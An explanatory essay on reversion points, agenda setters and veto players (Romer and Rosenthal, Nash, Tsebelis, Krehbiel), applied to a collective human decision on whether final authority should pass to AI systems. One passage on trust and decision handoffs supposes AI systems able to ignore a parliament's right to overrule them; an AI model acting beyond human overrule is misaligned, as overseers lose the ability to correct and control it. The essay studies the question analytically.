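# The status quo as reversion point: agenda setters, veto players and a collective decision on AI succession

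## What a reversion point is, and the question of AI succession

In political science, the reversion point of a collective decision is the outcome that takes effect if the group approves no proposal. A different reversion point can lead to a different outcome even when nobody in the group changes their mind. Suppose five friends run a chess club that rents a hall two evenings a week. Their preferred numbers of evenings are one, two, three, five and six, and each likes a lease less the further it is from their own number. The current lease is about to run out, and the club's secretary, who wants six evenings, has persuaded the landlord to offer five. A majority of the members must approve the new lease.

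The result depends on a clause at the bottom of the old lease. In one version, if the club doesn't sign a new lease, the old one lapses and the club loses its hall. In another, the old lease renews on the same terms and the club keeps its two evenings.

| Evenings the member wants | Vote on five evenings if the lease would lapse | Vote on five evenings if the lease would renew at two |
|---|---|---|
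| One | No | No |
| Two | No | No |
| Three | Yes | No |
| Five | Yes | Yes |
| Six | Yes | Yes |

The member who wants three evenings has the deciding vote. If the lease lapses, rejecting the proposal leaves the club with no hall, which is three evenings too few for this member. Five evenings is only two too many, so the proposal passes. If the lease renews, rejecting the proposal leaves the club with two evenings, which is only one too few, so the proposal fails. The club therefore plays five evenings a week with the lapsing lease and two with the renewing one, although the people, their wishes and the proposal are the same.

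### Status quo, disagreement point and default

The status quo is the state of affairs at the time of the decision. For the chess club it is two evenings a week, whatever the lease provides. With the renewing lease the status quo is also the reversion point, but with the lapsing lease the reversion point is having no hall.

Many authors use "status quo" for both the current state of affairs and the reversion point. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978), which set out the model of a single proposer facing a group of voters, defines the status quo as whatever prevails if the voters reject the proposal, which is the reversion point. Yet its example from Oregon shows how much the two can differ. School districts there needed voters' approval each year for any budget above the amount the law let them levy without a vote. Slightly simplified,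 that amount was B × 1.06^(t − 1916), where t is the current year and B is a base tied to what the district spent in 1916. By 1978 the multiplier had reached about 37. If voters in an imaginary district with a base of $10,000 rejected the budget, spending would fall from the status quo of $2 million a year to a reversion point of about $371,000. In many real districts the reversion point was zero.

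Romer and Rosenthal call the rule that sets the fallback a "reversion rule". They note that the law generally supplies this rule and that the proposer cannot change it. Under some rules spending reverts to zero, and under others it reverts to last year's budget. When a highway department asks voters to pay for a new bridge, the fallback is the old bridge, whatever its condition.

The reversion point closely resembles what economists call the disagreement point, which comes from John Nash's 1950 model of bargaining. In the model, two people can share a gain only if both agree, and the disagreement point is the pair of payoffs (d₁, d₂) they receive if they don't. Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of their gains over that point, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), where u₁ and u₂ are their payoffs from the deal. If two people are dividing £100, care only about the money and would otherwise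 get nothing, they split it evenly. If one of them would get £40 anyway, that person receives £70 and the other £30.

So a party with a better fallback gets a better deal, much as with a reversion point. But a disagreement point consists of payoffs, while a reversion point is a state of affairs that each party may value differently. Nash's bargainers must also both consent, so neither can end up worse off than if they had failed to agree. A majority vote can leave someone worse off, as when the chess club votes for five evenings because its lease would otherwise lapse, and the member who wanted one evening would rather have had no hall.

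A psychological default is more distantly related to a reversion point. An employee whose firm enrols everyone in a pension plan unless they tick a box may stay enrolled out of inertia, though they could leave by ticking it. A reversion point affects the result even without inertia. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, all the voters turn out and know exactly what they are choosing between, but the fallback still matters because no voter acting alone can put a different option on the ballot.

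### Proposers, voters and vetoes

A member's ideal point is the number of evenings that member likes best. Preferences are single-peaked when a person's satisfaction keeps rising up to the ideal point and keeps falling after it. The rate of decline can differ between the two sides; the chess example makes it equal only to simplify the arithmetic. A member who wanted either five evenings or none, because a half-hearted club isn't worth joining, would have two peaks, and the usual results about voting would not cover a club of such members.

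The member who wants three evenings is the median voter, with two members wanting fewer and two wanting more. If any member could propose any number of evenings, three would defeat every alternative. It would beat two with the votes of the members who want three, five and six, and it would beat five with the votes of those who want one, two and three. Romer and Rosenthal wrote against this textbook account of majority rule.

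Neither lease led to three evenings, because the secretary is an agenda setter, the party with the power to decide which proposal the others vote on. Romer and Rosenthal compare this power to a monopoly. The voters cannot hold out for the option they like best, because nobody will offer it. The setter may mean well, as in their typical case of a school superintendent who sincerely believes that the schools deserve more money. How much a setter can extract depends on how bad the fallback is for the voters.

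The winset is the set of outcomes that enough voters prefer to the reversion point, and it is one way to measure how much room the setter has. If we count only whole evenings, a majority of the chess club prefers any lease of one to five evenings over having no hall, so all five leases are in the winset when the reversion point is no hall. If the lease instead renews at two evenings, the winset contains only the three-evening lease. If it renews at three, the winset is empty because no other lease can win a majority against it. Outcomes with an empty winset make up the core.

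A veto player is a party whose consent is required for a change. Suppose the club's treasurer is the member who wants one evening, and the rules require the treasurer's signature on any new lease. The treasurer will then block the five-evening lease whichever clause applies, leaving the club with no hall if the old lease lapses and with two evenings if it renews. A veto lets its holder keep the group at the reversion point, but not choose what that point is.

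### What AI succession would be

Researchers developed these ideas to study school budgets and legislatures. The ideas are also relevant to a much larger decision, whether AI should at some point replace humanity as the ruling power.

AI succession is the passing of final authority over civilisation's future from humans to AI systems, whether or not humans survive. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, the philosopher Toby Ord said that humans, unlike blackbirds and orangutans, control their own destiny and the future of life on Earth, and that they owe this to something like their intelligence. A more intelligent creation could remove them from that position. Orangutans are still alive, and some live well, but they have no say in what happens to the forests.

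In a human-led world, humans keep final authority over large decisions, even if AI does nearly all of the work. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how people could defer to AI systems on how to resolve the dangers of powerful AI while keeping control of long-run questions of value, such as how Earth should be governed.

*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* takes up a distinction that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo drew in March 2026 between two ways of handing things over to AI. In a trust handoff, AI systems could seriously harm their principals if they chose to, and people rely on them not to. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the decisions, either outright or in practice because humans approve whatever the systems propose. A city whose AI runs the waterworks strictly on the engineers' orders has handed over trust,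 because the system could poison the supply, but hardly any decisions, because the engineers still choose what it does. A council that adopts an AI's draft budget unread every year has handed over decisions, but little trust if the AI has no access to the accounts and the council could stop using it at any time.

A civilisation that has made only a trust handoff is still led by humans, though only for as long as the AI systems behave. A decision handoff is closer to succession, but it still falls short if people can take the decisions back. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* considers such a return likely enough that humans shouldn't dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime. Cases where both handoffs have happened are harder to classify. A parliament may then keep a legal right to overrule AI systems that can ignore it, and that right hardly amounts to final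 authority.

Some people want succession, or something close to it. Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argued in 2026 that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future. Behind this view is a worry about moral error. An essay published by Forethought warns that AI could lock in the moral beliefs of 21st-century humans, and favours AI systems that work out what is best and do it, even where that differs greatly from current practice. Adelstein discusses several political forms, including elected AI representatives and political rights for digital minds, as well as a gradual loss of human influence, which would be a handoff in practice and would need no vote.

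### Deferral until after a long reflection

Deferral means postponing the decision on succession while some interim arrangement holds. The most ambitious version would postpone it until humanity had finished a "long reflection", an extended period for settling moral questions before taking irreversible steps.

The philosopher William MacAskill gave an early account of the idea in a January 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*. He argued that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery, so people today are probably making equally serious moral mistakes. Humanity should therefore first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then work out what is of value before settling the stars or building civilisation in one particular way. MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating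 for 10,000 years, which, compared with a future of billions of years, is like a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

Later in 2018, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill applied the idea to AI directly. He said that if people had obedient AI systems running the economy, it would be reckless to simply tell those systems to find out what is right and then do it, even for someone who believes, as he is inclined to, that there are moral truths to find. He preferred that AI systems do moral philosophy and offer arguments while humans make the judgements, or else that decisions be transferred to AI so gradually that it might take a very long time. He also thought events were very unlikely to go this way.

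Adelstein and MacAskill start from the same fear, that humanity will make its present moral mistakes permanent, but they give different advice. Much of their disagreement seems to be about whether humans need to keep making the decisions while the moral thinking goes on. The long reflection could end in succession, and in MacAskill's gradual version some of the transfer would happen along the way.

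The best-known statement of the long reflection is in Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. In the plan that the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* describes, humanity first reaches "existential security", where the risk of destroying its own future is low, then reflects, and only then sets about realising its potential. Ord writes, in a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, that people who had reached this security would have time "to reflect upon what we truly desire". Nobody has settled how long the reflection should take. Ord suggests centuries or more, and MacAskill has suggested as much as a million years.

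These authors were thinking mainly about the decision whether to spread to the stars. But the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre, describes the reflection more broadly, as something that might be warranted before any irreversible decision of immense importance (reproduced in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*). An AI succession that humans could not undo fits that description at least as well as settling space does.

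### Two questions about the fallback

Someone who proposes to defer usually has a human-led world in mind as the reversion point, the arrangement that holds in the meantime. Those who want humans to stay in charge could then get their way by withholding enough consent, even without winning the argument. Suppose 100 delegates decide, any change needs two-thirds of them, and 60 favour succession. Humans stay in charge if the fallback is a human-led world, but AI rules if the fallback is AI rule, because the 40 opponents are too few to change it. Voting theorists call a rule neutral if it treats the alternatives alike, so that swapping their labels swaps the result. The two-thirds rule isn't neutral because it favours the fallback, and in this example the choice of fallback decides the outcome even though the delegates' votes are the same.

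The second question is whether choosing that fallback is itself a decision about succession. The chess club had a lease clause and Oregon had a statute, but no comparable text specifies who governs civilisation if nobody can agree. A human-led world is the status quo because humans hold authority now, but whether it would persist without an agreement is an open factual question. If it would not, someone has to secure it. The EA Forum entry records a similar objection to the long reflection, citing Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson, whose 2021 post is titled *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. The objection is that making the world safe enough to reflect in would almost certainly require large, irreversible choices about matters such as global governance and cognitive enhancement, which are among the choices the reflection was meant to postpone.

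## The setter model: how the fallback strengthens or limits the proposer

Romer and Rosenthal worked out how the fallback affects public spending, using a model with one proposer, one vote and a fallback that neither side can change.

### Why the median voter loses control

The textbook result that majority rule produces the median voter's ideal point assumes competition between proposals. Suppose two candidates for mayor each promise a level of spending, voters choose the promise nearer to what they want, and the median voter wants $40 million. If one candidate promises $60 million, the other can promise $55 million and win everyone who wants less than $57.5 million, which is more than half the electorate. The first can then promise $50 million. This continues until both promise $40 million, since a candidate who then promised anything else would lose. Romer and Rosenthal point out that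 economists who relied on this result usually did not model the competition.

In a referendum on a school budget, voters choose only between the proposal and the fallback. If the fallback is to close the schools, a proposal of 60 may win easily.

### The setter's problem

The setter in the model wants the largest budget that will pass, and knows every voter's preferences. Each voter compares the proposal with the fallback and votes for the better one, and a voter who finds them equally good votes for the proposal. Let E be the proposed spending and n the number of voters, and let bᵢ(E) be 1 if voter i votes yes and 0 if voter i votes no. The setter's problem is then to

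maximise E, subject to b₁(E) + b₂(E) + … + bₙ(E) ≥ n/2.

Voters care about the public service and their own spending money, and a higher E means higher taxes. Romer and Rosenthal show that, under standard assumptions about tastes and taxes, each voter has single-peaked preferences over E. A voter therefore accepts a range of budgets around their ideal point, and the range narrows as the fallback improves. A voter who prefers the fallback to every budget on offer accepts none of them.

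Proposition 1 compares two fallbacks, one of which is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one. If the setter can get a budget passed against each, the worse fallback never leads to a smaller budget. A voter who likes a budget at least as much as the better fallback also likes it at least as much as the worse one. The largest budget that passes against the better fallback would therefore also pass against the worse one, and a larger budget might pass too.

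But voters often disagree about which fallback is worse. If the fallback drops from 20 to 10, a voter who wants to spend 5 is pleased. Proposition 2 covers this case, where the fallbacks are different levels of spending under the same taxes. As long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal point, lowering it can't reduce the budget the setter gets, and may raise it.

The proof uses the fact that a person with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three amounts last. Suppose the proposal is 60 and the fallback is either 20 or 10. A voter who prefers 60 to 20 must also prefer 20 to 10, since otherwise 20, the middle amount, would rank last. That voter therefore prefers 60 to 10. So the setter loses no votes when the fallback drops from 20 to 10, and may gain some.

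If the fallback is at or above the median voter's ideal point, no larger budget can win a majority against it. A setter who wants the largest possible budget therefore leaves the fallback in place.

### The formula on a single line

*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) reviews a simpler version of the model in which everyone, including the setter, judges an outcome only by its distance from their ideal point, so the setter no longer always wants more. The setter is a legislature that sends bills to a president, but the same reasoning works for a referendum because the median voter can stand in for the majority. When the setter proposes spending more than the fallback, everyone who wants to spend more than the median voter will agree if the median voter does, and everyone who wants to spend less will refuse if the median voter does.

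Let m be the median voter's ideal point, s the setter's ideal point, which is above m, and q the reversion point. The median voter accepts any outcome that is no further from m than q is. When q is below m, these are the outcomes from q up to 2m − q, which is the mirror image of q on the other side of m. The setter proposes the acceptable outcome nearest to s, which leads to three cases:

- If q is below m, the outcome is the smaller of s and 2m − q.
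- If q lies between m and s, the outcome is q, because the setter wants more and the median voter wants less.
- If q is above s, the outcome is s, because both of them want less than q and the median voter prefers s to q.

Suppose the median voter wants to spend 40 and the setter wants to spend 100.

| Reversion point (q) | What the median voter accepts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 80 | 80 |
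| 20 | 20 to 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 40 only | 40 |
| 60 | 20 to 60 | 60 |
| 120 | 0 to 120 | 100 |

When the fallback is zero, the town spends 80, twice what the median voter wants. Since 80 is as far from 40 as zero is, the median voter is no better off than if the vote had failed, and the setter takes the whole gain from the deal. Each million added to the fallback takes a million off the final budget, until at a fallback of 40 the setter has no power.

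The setter's power has clear limits. For any fallback from 40 to 100, the setter can't change anything, and no fallback between zero and 40 gets the setter all the way to 100. Squintani's lecture notes, *Models of Elections*, describe the setter as "powerful, but not a dictator". Lupia's (2004) teaching slides, *A bridge from extensive form games to spatial models*, present the model as a test of the idea that control of the agenda brings unlimited power.

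A setter with more modest aims would get closer to what it wants, and the median voter would also be better off. A setter that wanted only 70 would get exactly 70 with any fallback of 10 or less. With a fallback of zero, the outcome would then be 30 away from the median voter's ideal point instead of 40.

The figure of 80 depends partly on how voters break ties, because the median voter is indifferent between 80 and nothing. Romer and Rosenthal assume such voters vote yes, while Miller (2000), in *Veto Games*, has the proposer stop just short of 80, which barely changes the outcome.

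The other detail, the assumption that people dislike overspending and underspending equally, matters more. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, uses the term "reservation policy" for the largest policy a voter likes at least as much as the fallback. This policy can be closer to the voter's ideal than the fallback is, or farther from it. Suppose each million of underspending bothers the median voter twice as much as a million of overspending. With a fallback of zero, the reservation policy rises from 80 to 120, and the setter gets the full 100.

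### Why a worse fallback helps the setter

The setter offers voters only one alternative, in effect threatening them with the fallback if they reject it. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that the worse the fallback is for voters, the stronger this threat is and the more the setter can get. In the example, the median voter would like to spend 40 but would rather spend 79 than have no schools.

Miller finds the same pattern when Congress writes bills and the president can veto them. If the fallback is far from what the president wants, the president will sign almost any bill, even one written entirely to Congress's taste, so the veto has little or no influence on the law. Miller expects this to be common with spending bills, where the fallback tends to be extreme. If the fallback is close to the president's ideal point, Congress has very little room to change policy. By the same reasoning, someone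 proposing AI succession would have more leverage over people who dread a human-led world than over people who are content with it.

Romer and Rosenthal also show that, counterintuitively, a large majority of voters can be better off when officials may raise some money without a vote than when every dollar needs approval. If the school board in the example needs approval for everything, the fallback is zero and the town spends 80. If the board may levy 30 without a vote, the fallback is 30, and the most it can get approved is 50. Everyone whose ideal point is below 65 prefers 50 to 80.

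The allowance helps the median voter because a threat to fall back to 30 is much weaker than a threat to close the schools. But it shouldn't be too generous, because with an allowance of 90, the board would simply levy 90, and the median voter would be worse off than with no allowance.

Romer and Rosenthal applied this reasoning to a bill before Congress in 1976. The Government Economy and Spending Reform Act would have had Congress review federal programmes from a base of zero at least every five years, to get rid of those that had outlived their use. But they thought a zero base might strengthen agencies whose programmes most members wanted to keep, because an overworked committee might approve a bloated budget to avoid having no programme at all. This was speculation beyond their formal model, and it depends on the agencies keeping control of the proposals.

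### The bridge and its three voters

In the formula above, the median voter decides the vote whatever the fallback is. Romer and Rosenthal use a bridge example to show that this isn't always true. A highway department wants to build a new bridge, which would require destroying the old one. Residents would pay through a special charge. Three voters decide by majority, and the department wants to spend as much as it can. The fallback is the old bridge, which may be in any condition from dangerous to excellent.

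Romer and Rosenthal give the example as a diagram without numbers. The table uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars, that produce the same pattern. Voter 1 would ideally spend 10 on a new bridge, voter 2 would spend 20 and voter 3 would spend 30. The column under each voter shows the range of spending they would accept rather than keep the old bridge.

| Old bridge | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Most that can pass | Decisive voter |
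|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near collapse | 1–66 | 2–60 | 3–40 | 60 | Voter 2 |
| Bad | 2–38 | 4–40 | 14–36 | 38 | Voter 1 |
| Poor | 3–31 | 8–35 | 18–34 | 34 | Voter 3 |
| Fair | 5–24 | 12–30 | 22–33 | 30 | Voter 2 |
| Good | 7–17 | 16–25 | 26–32 | 17 | Voter 1 |
| Excellent | 9–13 | 18–22 | 28–31 | Nothing | None |

The decisive voter is the one whose upper limit stops the department from asking for more. When the bridge is near collapse, voter 1 wants to spend only 10 but will accept up to 66 to avoid losing it. The department can therefore count on voter 1's support and raises its proposal to voter 2's limit of 60. All three voters would prefer spending 30 to spending 60, but none of them can propose it.

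Voter 1's limit falls fastest as the old bridge improves, and in the second row it caps the proposal at 38. By the third row the department does better to give up on voter 1 and seek the votes of voters 2 and 3. The proposal is then capped first at voter 3's limit and, as the bridge improves further, at voter 2's. When the old bridge is good, voters 2 and 3 no longer agree on any amount, because voter 3 won't replace it for less than 26 and voter 2 won't pay more than 25. The department has to go back to voters 1 and 2, and the largest budget that can pass drops from 30 to 17. Romer and Rosenthal attribute such jumps to the small number of voters, and expect a nearly smooth decline in a large electorate.

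Voter 2 has the median ideal point in all six rows but is decisive in only two. The setter therefore has to know how each voter values the fallback as well as what the median voter wants, because voters with the same ideal point can value the fallback very differently.

The condition of the old bridge also shouldn't affect the best size for a new one. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it affects only whether the old bridge is worth replacing. But the department in the example builds the most expensive bridge when the old one is worst.

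Romer and Rosenthal also consider a setter who wants more spending than the other voters do, but not unlimited spending. If voter 3 controlled the proposal, the town would spend 30 in each of the first four rows. With the department as setter, the town would spend twice that when the old bridge is near collapse, and the same amount when it is fair. When the old bridge is good, voter 3 would keep it, because no new bridge that voter 3 likes better could win another voter's support.

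### Closed and open rules

The setter in these examples works under what legislators call a closed rule. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, define this as a rule that lets the whole body choose only between a committee's proposal and the status quo. Under an open rule, the body can replace the proposal with any alternative.

An open rule would undo most of the setter's advantage. Suppose again that the median voter wants 40 and the fallback is zero. If the setter proposes 80, somebody can move to amend it to 40, which then defeats every other amount. The result is also 40 if the fallback is 20. But the setter may still be able to keep the subject off the agenda. With a fallback of 60, a setter who wants 100 would rather propose nothing than see the others amend its proposal down to 40.

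A simple model of legislators dividing a fixed sum of money illustrates how much a proposer can lose when others may amend the proposal. Squintani sets out David Baron and John Ferejohn's 1989 version, in which a randomly chosen legislator makes the proposal. With three very patient legislators, the proposer can expect about two-thirds of the money under a closed rule, which bars amendments, but only about two-fifths under an open one.

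In *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, Kormendi and Plott (1980) compared the two procedures in an experiment with business students at the University of Chicago. Committees of five had to agree on a point on a plane. Each student's reward depended on how close the chosen point was to their assigned ideal point. If a committee failed to agree, the outcome was a point far from all five ideal points. Under open amendment, the committees settled on average about two units from the point that theory predicts for majority rule. In other committees, only one student could propose amendments. When that student's ideal point was about 130 units from the predicted point, decisions landed on average roughly 50 units from the predicted point, in that student's direction.

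So controlling amendments gave the proposer a large advantage, but a smaller one than the setter model implies. The fallback was so bad that all five students would have preferred the proposer's ideal point to it, so a setter making a single final offer should have got that point. But these committees could talk before voting, and the proposer could revise the offer, so the other members had some room to hold out for a better one.

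Closed rules are common. In the US House of Representatives, the Rules Committee, which the speaker controls, decides which amendments members may offer to most important bills. The committee's *Special Rule Types* describes a range from open to closed rules, with structured rules in between that allow only certain amendments. According to Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members' Power to Change Bills* (2026), the committee barred all amendments to about 84% of the measures it sent to the floor in 2025.

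Because the House sets its own rules by majority vote, a closed rule needs majority support. Gilligan and Krehbiel explain this support as a way to encourage committees to develop expertise. A committee has little reason to study a subject if everyone else will rewrite its bill. A closed rule gives it more influence, and so more reason to learn what different policies would do. The House may gain more from better information than it loses by giving up amendments, as long as the committee's aims aren't too different from its own and the expertise isn't too hard to acquire.

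The bridge example also provides an argument for a closed rule. Suppose the old bridge is good and the three voters can propose anything. A new bridge for 17 beats the old bridge with the support of voters 1 and 2. A bridge for 20 then beats the one for 17 with the support of voters 2 and 3. But voters 1 and 3 prefer the old bridge to one that costs 20, so the group is back where it started. With a single proposer, a vote always settles the matter, which Romer and Rosenthal count as an advantage, though here the terms suit the department.

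### What the model assumes

Rosenthal (1990) acknowledged in his later survey, *The Setter Model*, that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". It assumes a single vote, so the voters can't reject a budget of 80 in the hope of a better offer next month. It also assumes that everyone turns out and votes independently, and that nobody forms coalitions or trades a vote on schools for a vote on roads. Romer and Rosenthal expected people who want low spending to try to break the setter's monopoly, and left open whether competition for the setter's position would restore the median voter's outcome.

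The setter also knows exactly what every voter will accept, and so never loses a vote. Cameron and McCarty conclude from this that the rarity of presidential vetoes is no evidence that the veto power is weak. With full information, Congress never sends a bill that the president would veto, but the threat of a veto still changes what Congress proposes. In practice, voters do reject budgets and presidents do veto bills, and Evdokimov studies a setter who is unsure what voters want and can make a new offer after a defeat.

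Finally, the model assumes that the setter can't choose the fallback. This was reasonable for Oregon's school boards, because a state formula set their fallback, which also gave Romer and Rosenthal a way to test their predictions. It is less safe for a highway department that also maintains the old bridge. By neglecting repairs until a good bridge was near collapse, the department could raise the largest budget it could get approved from $17 million to $60 million.

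## Veto players: which changes can pass when several parties must agree

In the setter model, a school budget needs only one majority to pass, but many decisions need the separate consent of several parties. The political scientist George Tsebelis introduced a general theory of such decisions in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) and expanded it in the book *Veto Players* (2002).

Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls veto players institutional if they owe their position to a constitution, like the US president, House and Senate. Partisan veto players are the parties in a governing coalition, each of which can block a change because the government depends on its support. To count a country's veto players, Tsebelis starts with the institutions. If a stable coalition controls a chamber, he replaces the chamber with the coalition's parties. He then removes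 any player whose veto makes no difference. By this method, Italy and the United States both have many veto players, although Italy has a parliamentary system with many parties and the United States has a presidential system with two. Britain and Greece had only one when Tsebelis was writing.

Tsebelis wanted to know how much policy can change in each system. He uses the term "policy stability" for the impossibility of large departures from the status quo, and measures it by the size of the winset. With several veto players, the winset contains only the outcomes they all prefer to the reversion point. A small winset rules out major changes, and the minor changes that remain may not be worth the trouble of passing.

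Tsebelis usually writes of the winset of the status quo, but he acknowledges that "default outcome" would be more accurate than "status quo". He also takes no position on whether stability is good, since people will want it only if they like the default outcome.

### A coalition of three parties

Suppose three parties govern together and must all agree to any change in spending on public housing. Their ideal points are 20, 50 and 80 billion a year, and each party judges an amount only by its distance from its ideal point. As in the setter model, a party with ideal point x accepts anything between the reversion point q and 2x − q, the point equally far from x on the other side.

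If spending stays at 60 without an agreement, no change can pass, because the party at 80 refuses any cut and the other two refuse any increase. The same is true of every reversion point from 20 to 80, because any move would take spending further from at least one party's ideal point. This range is called the core. When every party has a veto, the core on a single line runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest.

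Now suppose the housing law is about to expire, and spending will drop to 10 if the parties don't agree. All three want more than 10. The party at 20 accepts up to 30, the party at 50 up to 90 and the party at 80 up to 150, so only amounts up to 30 can pass.

| Reversion point | Amounts that can pass | Outcome if the party at 20 proposes | Outcome if the party at 50 proposes | Outcome if the party at 80 proposes |
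|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 10 | Up to 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 60 | None | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 90 | Down to 70 | 70 | 70 | 80 |

With a fallback of 10, a setter at 50 and a setter at 80 both get 30, because each needs the agreement of the party at 20. If two votes out of three were enough, the setter at 80 could get 80 with the support of the party at 50.

The party whose ideal point is nearest the fallback therefore limits how far policy can change, even when another party writes the proposal. Its influence is mostly the power to block. The party at 20 can stop spending from rising above 30, but it can't get the 20 it wants unless it controls the agenda. Tsebelis also finds that the agenda setter matters less as the winset shrinks. In the table, the choice of setter changes the outcome by up to 20 when the fallback is zero, by 10 when the fallback is 10, and not at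 all when it is 60.

If AI succession needed the consent of several parties, perhaps including the United States and China, and humans would stay in charge if any party refused, the party most content with human rule would limit which changes could pass. To pass a change it opposed, the others would have to persuade it, compensate it or do without its consent.

### Number, distance and cohesion

Adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset. Any change that passes with four veto players would also pass if one of them lost its veto, since the other three agreed to it. Whether a new player shrinks the winset depends on the level of spending it prefers. If a party at 5 joins the coalition when the fallback is 10, no change can pass, because it wants less spending while the others want more. A party at 40 would accept anything from 10 to 70, which includes everything the first three could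 agree on, so its veto makes no difference.

The party at 40 illustrates what Tsebelis calls the absorption rule, which says that a veto player inside the core of the others has no effect on what can pass. For example, if the proposal is 28 and the fallback is 10, the midpoint is 19, and every party with an ideal point above 19 prefers the proposal. The parties at 20 and 80 are both above 19, so every party between them is too. The rule therefore also applies to the party at 50, and only two of the three veto players in this coalition affect what can pass.

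A veto player outside the core may also make no difference, but only for some fallbacks. A party at 95 would accept an increase from 10 to 30, but it would block a cut from 90 to 80 that the other three would all support.

Tsebelis illustrates the absorption rule with France. A government there can act by ordinance, which needs the president's signature, or by law, which the president can't veto. When President François Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority in parliament, he refused to sign its government's ordinances, so the majority had to pass the same measures as laws. If the president belongs to the majority, the choice of procedure makes no political difference, because the majority's parties absorb his veto.

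As veto players move apart along a line, the winset shrinks or stays the same. If the party at 20 moved to 15, the highest spending that could pass from a fallback of 10 would drop from 30 to 20. If the party at 80 moved to 100 instead, that limit would stay at 30. But the core would run from 20 to 100, so the parties could no longer agree to cut spending from a fallback of 90.

Cohesion is the degree to which the members of a collective veto player, such as a chamber or a party, agree with one another. When members' positions lie on a single line, cohesion makes no difference under majority rule, because the chamber accepts whatever its median member accepts. It matters when the chamber decides two things at once, such as the defence budget and the social security budget. Different majorities can form behind different packages, and a divided chamber may accept a package that a single decision-maker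 at its centre would reject.

Tsebelis measures this with the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the members in half. If the yolk has radius r and its centre is at distance d from the fallback, every package the chamber could accept lies within d + 2r of that centre. For one person, r is zero. If d is 10, a person accepts only packages within 10 of their ideal point, while a chamber whose yolk has a radius of 1 might accept some that are up to 12 from its centre. Policy is therefore easier to change when veto players are divided internally, but harder to change when they are divided from each other. Tsebelis suggests this could explain why President Clinton's ambitious health-care plan failed but smaller reforms were possible later. Three individuals in the positions of the House, the Senate and the president could not have agreed on any change, but the divisions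 within the two chambers left some room for small ones.

### The gridlock interval

The effect of cohesion reverses when a chamber needs a supermajority. Change is then easier in a united chamber, because its more reluctant members are closer to its centre. A large enough minority can veto change under such a rule, though no single member can. Krehbiel (1996) showed what this implies for the US Congress in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*.

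In the Senate, opponents of a bill can filibuster, prolonging debate to prevent a vote, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to stop them. *Revolving Gridlock*, a book on US policymaking that builds on Krehbiel's model, ranks the senators from 1, the most liberal, to 100, the most conservative. A bill that makes policy more conservative needs the 41st senator, because the 60 senators most willing to support it are numbers 41 to 100. A bill that makes policy more liberal needs the 60th, because its most willing supporters are numbers 1 to 60. If current policy lies between the ideal points of these two senators, one of them will join a filibuster against any change.

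A president's veto widens this gridlock interval because overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, including 67 senators. The interval runs from the 41st senator to the 67th under a conservative president, and from the 34th to the 60th under a liberal one. These limits assume that the president is further from the centre than the senator whose vote would decide the override. A more moderate president would sign some bills that this senator opposes, and that end of the interval would then be the president's ideal point.

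The gridlock interval is a core with a pivotal politician at each end. Everyone between them is absorbed, like the party at 50 in the coalition. Policies outside the interval can change, but only within limits. Suppose each senator's ideal point equals their rank and current policy is at 38. The 41st senator will accept nothing beyond 44, which is as far from 41 as 38 is, although half the Senate would like to go past 50.

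*Revolving Gridlock* applies the model to the federal minimum wage. In 1977 Congress voted to raise it in steps from $2.30 to $3.35 an hour. After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, liberal senators had enough votes to filibuster a cut but not to override his veto of an increase. In 1988 only 53 senators voted to end a filibuster against raising the wage. The legal minimum stayed at $3.35, but inflation kept reducing what it could buy, so the fallback fell in real terms. Eventually the wage was so low that it fell outside the gridlock interval, and Congress could raise it under the next Republican president.

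Krehbiel concludes that gridlock is common whether one party controls both Congress and the presidency or the parties split control. In his later book, *Pivotal Politics*, he uses the same reasoning to explain why bills that pass usually have support from both parties.

Some supermajority requirements are less obvious. The European Parliament needs an absolute majority of all its members to propose certain amendments, so every absence counts as a no. Tsebelis points out that if a quarter of the members are away, an amendment needs two-thirds of those present, and if half are away, it needs all of them.

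### Criticisms of the theory

The theory gives exact answers only when researchers know where the reversion point is, and they often have to guess. Ganghof and Schulze (2015), in *Vetospieler und Institutionen*, explain that the size of the core can then serve as a rough guide, since a larger core is more likely to contain the reversion point. If the reversion point for housing spending were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, it would have a 60% chance of falling within the coalition's core of 20 to 80.

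But Woon and Cook (2015), in *Competing Gridlock Models and Status Quo Policies*, object that an even spread of policies contradicts the theory. Past decisions determine where policies are today, and a policy that has moved into the gridlock interval should stay there. Their method takes this history into account, and its results support a role for supermajority rules, but also for party leaders' control of the agenda, mainly on the most prominent bills.

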